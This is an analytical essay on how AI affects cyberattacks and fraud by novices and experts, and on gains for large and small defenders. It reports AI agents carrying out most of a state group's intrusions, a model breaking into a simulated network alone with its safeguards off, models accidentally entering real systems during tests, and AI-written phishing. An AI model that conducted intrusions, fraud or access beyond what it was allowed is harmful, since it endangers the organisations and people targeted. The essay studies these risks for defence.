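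That November, Anthropic described a much more capable user, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the group had to check its results, which would be harder for a beginner.

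Other companies reported less dramatic cases in 2025. Google found in January that state groups used its Gemini models mainly to speed up familiar work such as research and translation. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in October about the attackers it had caught.

By late 2026, skilled groups were using agents on a larger scale. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft linked ARTEX to a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked another Chinese group to a campaign against more than 200 organisations. Even with an AI agent, this skilled group planted malicious software at only nine of them, fewer than 5%.

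These cases show that both skilled and unskilled attackers use AI, but not which group is larger or gains more. Companies know only about the misusers they catch. If 300 unskilled people and 100 skilled ones misuse a model, and its maker catches 20% of the unskilled and 2% of the skilled, it will catch 60 unskilled people and 2 skilled ones. Unskilled people will then make up 97% of the known cases but only 75% of the misusers.

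The bias could also run in the opposite direction if companies investigate states more thoroughly or prefer to publish cases about them. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* attributes the figure in its title to the NCSC's chief executive, but infrastructure is a natural target for states, so the figure is weak evidence about who attacks hotels.

Companies also miss people who use open-weight models. Removing a tool from public view may not stop it spreading. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels online between June and November, and about 90% of them first appeared after the developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub in October. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

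### An AI that breaks in alone

Tests without human users show what an agent could do for anyone who had it. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports such a test on three OpenAI models. The test used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had passed a security review.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last attempt, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

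The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of defenders could matter a lot, because the NCSC found that current attack frameworks are easy to detect. Twelve successes in a row show that the model can reliably beat this network, but they don't show that it would beat 12 different ones.

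But many real networks are easier to enter than this one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as passwords left exposed.

The test didn't measure uplift, but it suggests that AI can greatly reduce the skill needed for the break-in itself. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give unskilled attackers no help with moving through a network. An agent that gets through a whole network alone provides that help, and a novice and an expert who gave it the same goal might get much the same result. The expert would still be better at choosing a valuable target, avoiding detection and making money from the stolen data.

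Novices can also make up for a lack of skill by paying for more attempts, because they can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Ten attempts at $168 each would cost $1,680. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the same ten would cost about $130 one year later. But a novice would first need a model this capable without safeguards, and the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has them.

### Trials with human attackers

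Few trials have compared novices and experts on security tasks. In *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Meta tested its Llama 3 model with 62 employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems. Each attempted one practice break-in using only the internet and then a different one using the model as well. The novices got somewhat further with the model and the experts slightly less far, but neither change was statistically significant.

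The direction of the result fits the idea that AI substitutes for skill, but the evidence is very weak. Everyone used the model on the second task, so the novices may have improved through practice. With 31 people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a useful gain. It tested a chatbot, which left people to carry out every step themselves, so a trial with current agents might have a completely different result.

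A better trial would randomly assign novices and experts to attack a practice network with either an AI agent or only ordinary tools. Unlike a laboratory trial in biology, it would need no dangerous materials, and each attempt would cost a few hundred dollars. The network would need active defenders, because experts' main advantage might be evading them.

### Fraud

Many frauds need only a convincing story, not a break-in. A fraudster who writes poor English once needed a partner who wrote it well, but can now get fluent English from a language model in seconds. This is probably the clearest way AI helps unskilled criminals, and the NCSC's 2024 forecast gave this help its highest rating.

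In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent each of 101 people one of four kinds of deceptive message and counted how many clicked the link.

| Message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic | 12% |
| Written by human experts for that person | 54% |
| Written by AI for that person | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by a person | 56% |

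AI would raise the success rate of a person who could otherwise send only generic messages by 42 percentage points, but it would not make an expert's messages more persuasive. The groups had only about 25 people each, so AI's messages could be considerably better or worse than the experts', though they are almost certainly better than generic ones.

Experts could still gain as much as novices by saving time. Suppose an expert takes half an hour to write a personal message, and AI takes a minute. Without AI, the expert sends 16 messages in an eight-hour day and gets about 9 clicks, while a novice who sends a generic message every minute gets about 58. With AI, both send 480 personal messages and get about 259 clicks. The expert therefore gains about 250 clicks a day and the novice about 201, although the novice gains far more per message.

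Getting someone to click a link is also only an early step in stealing their money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses to internet crime in 2024. About 193,000 complaints of phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information) accounted for only $70 million of this, or roughly $360 each. Some 48,000 complaints of investment fraud accounted for $6.6 billion, or about $137,000 each. Some investment frauds may have begun with a phishing message, but most of the money was lost through much more persuasion than a single email.

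AI can help with long conversations too. A fraudster still has to receive the money and hide where it went, which takes bank accounts and accomplices. Organised groups already have these, so they may profit more from the same persuasive messages. The loss figures can't show whether this happens, because they don't record the fraudsters' skill or use of AI.

AI may also lead new people to commit fraud, much as delegating to a program led people to cheat in the dice experiments. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. This is plausible for existing criminals, but it leaves out people who might start. For example, a shopkeeper might let an AI agent write fake reviews without ever deciding to commit fraud.

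Potential victims also use AI. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. AI may still cause more fraud than it prevents, because a fraudster can send one message to thousands of people, while a person who checks a suspicious message usually protects only themselves. People who suspect a scam enough to ask about it were also already less likely to fall for it.

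### What defenders gain

The best-documented gain for defenders is in finding and repairing flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, collections of code that many programs share. In some cases, Claude repaired flaws first. Such proofs used to take experts years. Each proof covers only the property it states, so a library proven never to crash in a certain way can still be insecure in another.

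The British government tested AI on its own networks in a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS. The pilot found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical, and went so well that the government expanded it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Software makers are also fixing flaws faster. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed over a thousand in one month.

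Whether defenders gain more than attackers is disputed even within the NCSC. Its annual report argues that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own their systems and can change them. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, has argued that AI will help attackers more for now. An attacker's agent can try something, see whether it worked and try again, while a defender's agent works on systems that people are using, where it is often unclear whether a change has improved security. If the defender's agent blocks the wrong connection, it may shut down the company.

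These views are compatible if defenders' advantage takes time to build. Chismon's argument also implies that judgement matters more in defence than in attack. An attacker can check the agent's work by seeing how the target responds, but a defender needs somebody who can decide whether a repair is safe and take responsibility for it. AI may therefore substitute for skill more in attack and complement it more in defence.

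AI assistance can put unskilled defenders at risk. In the 2023 study *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe it was secure. Current models write much better code than that assistant did, but a beginner still can't easily check it.

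### Large and small defenders

In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC thought there was only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for cyberdefence by 2027. It expected a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that didn't. Money is one reason for this divide. The British government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's infrastructure and economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive agents. A small hotel, by contrast, may have no employee who works on security.

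Small organisations can still benefit from work they didn't pay for. If Anthropic or a large software company fixes a shared library, every program that uses it can become safer. Like M-PESA's customers, users of these programs rely on another organisation's capacity.

However, only people who install the repair benefit from it. Attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, and the NCSC expects AI to shorten the few days they now need to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. Suppose a large company installs repairs within two days and a hotel installs them once a month. If attackers need 20 days to exploit a flaw, the hotel will be exposed to about a third of new flaws before it updates. If AI cuts this to 5 days, the hotel will be exposed to about five-sixths of them, while the company will still update in time. Faster repairs by software makers can therefore leave slow customers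 worse off, unless the makers install the repairs automatically.

A hotel could avoid this problem by renting its booking system from a cloud company that handles security. It would then depend on that company, and the breaches in Japan show how one break-in can spread to many customers. Renting is probably still a good choice for a hotel with no security staff.

Well-resourced defenders therefore probably gain more from using AI themselves, while small ones gain mainly through their suppliers. The evidence is mostly forecasts and examples, because nobody seems to have run a randomised trial comparing break-ins at large and small organisations given the same defensive AI. Large organisations may also be slow to act. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports that experts blamed slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for letting the damage spread. A small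 firm whose owner can approve a repair the same day might do better than a large one that needs several approvals.
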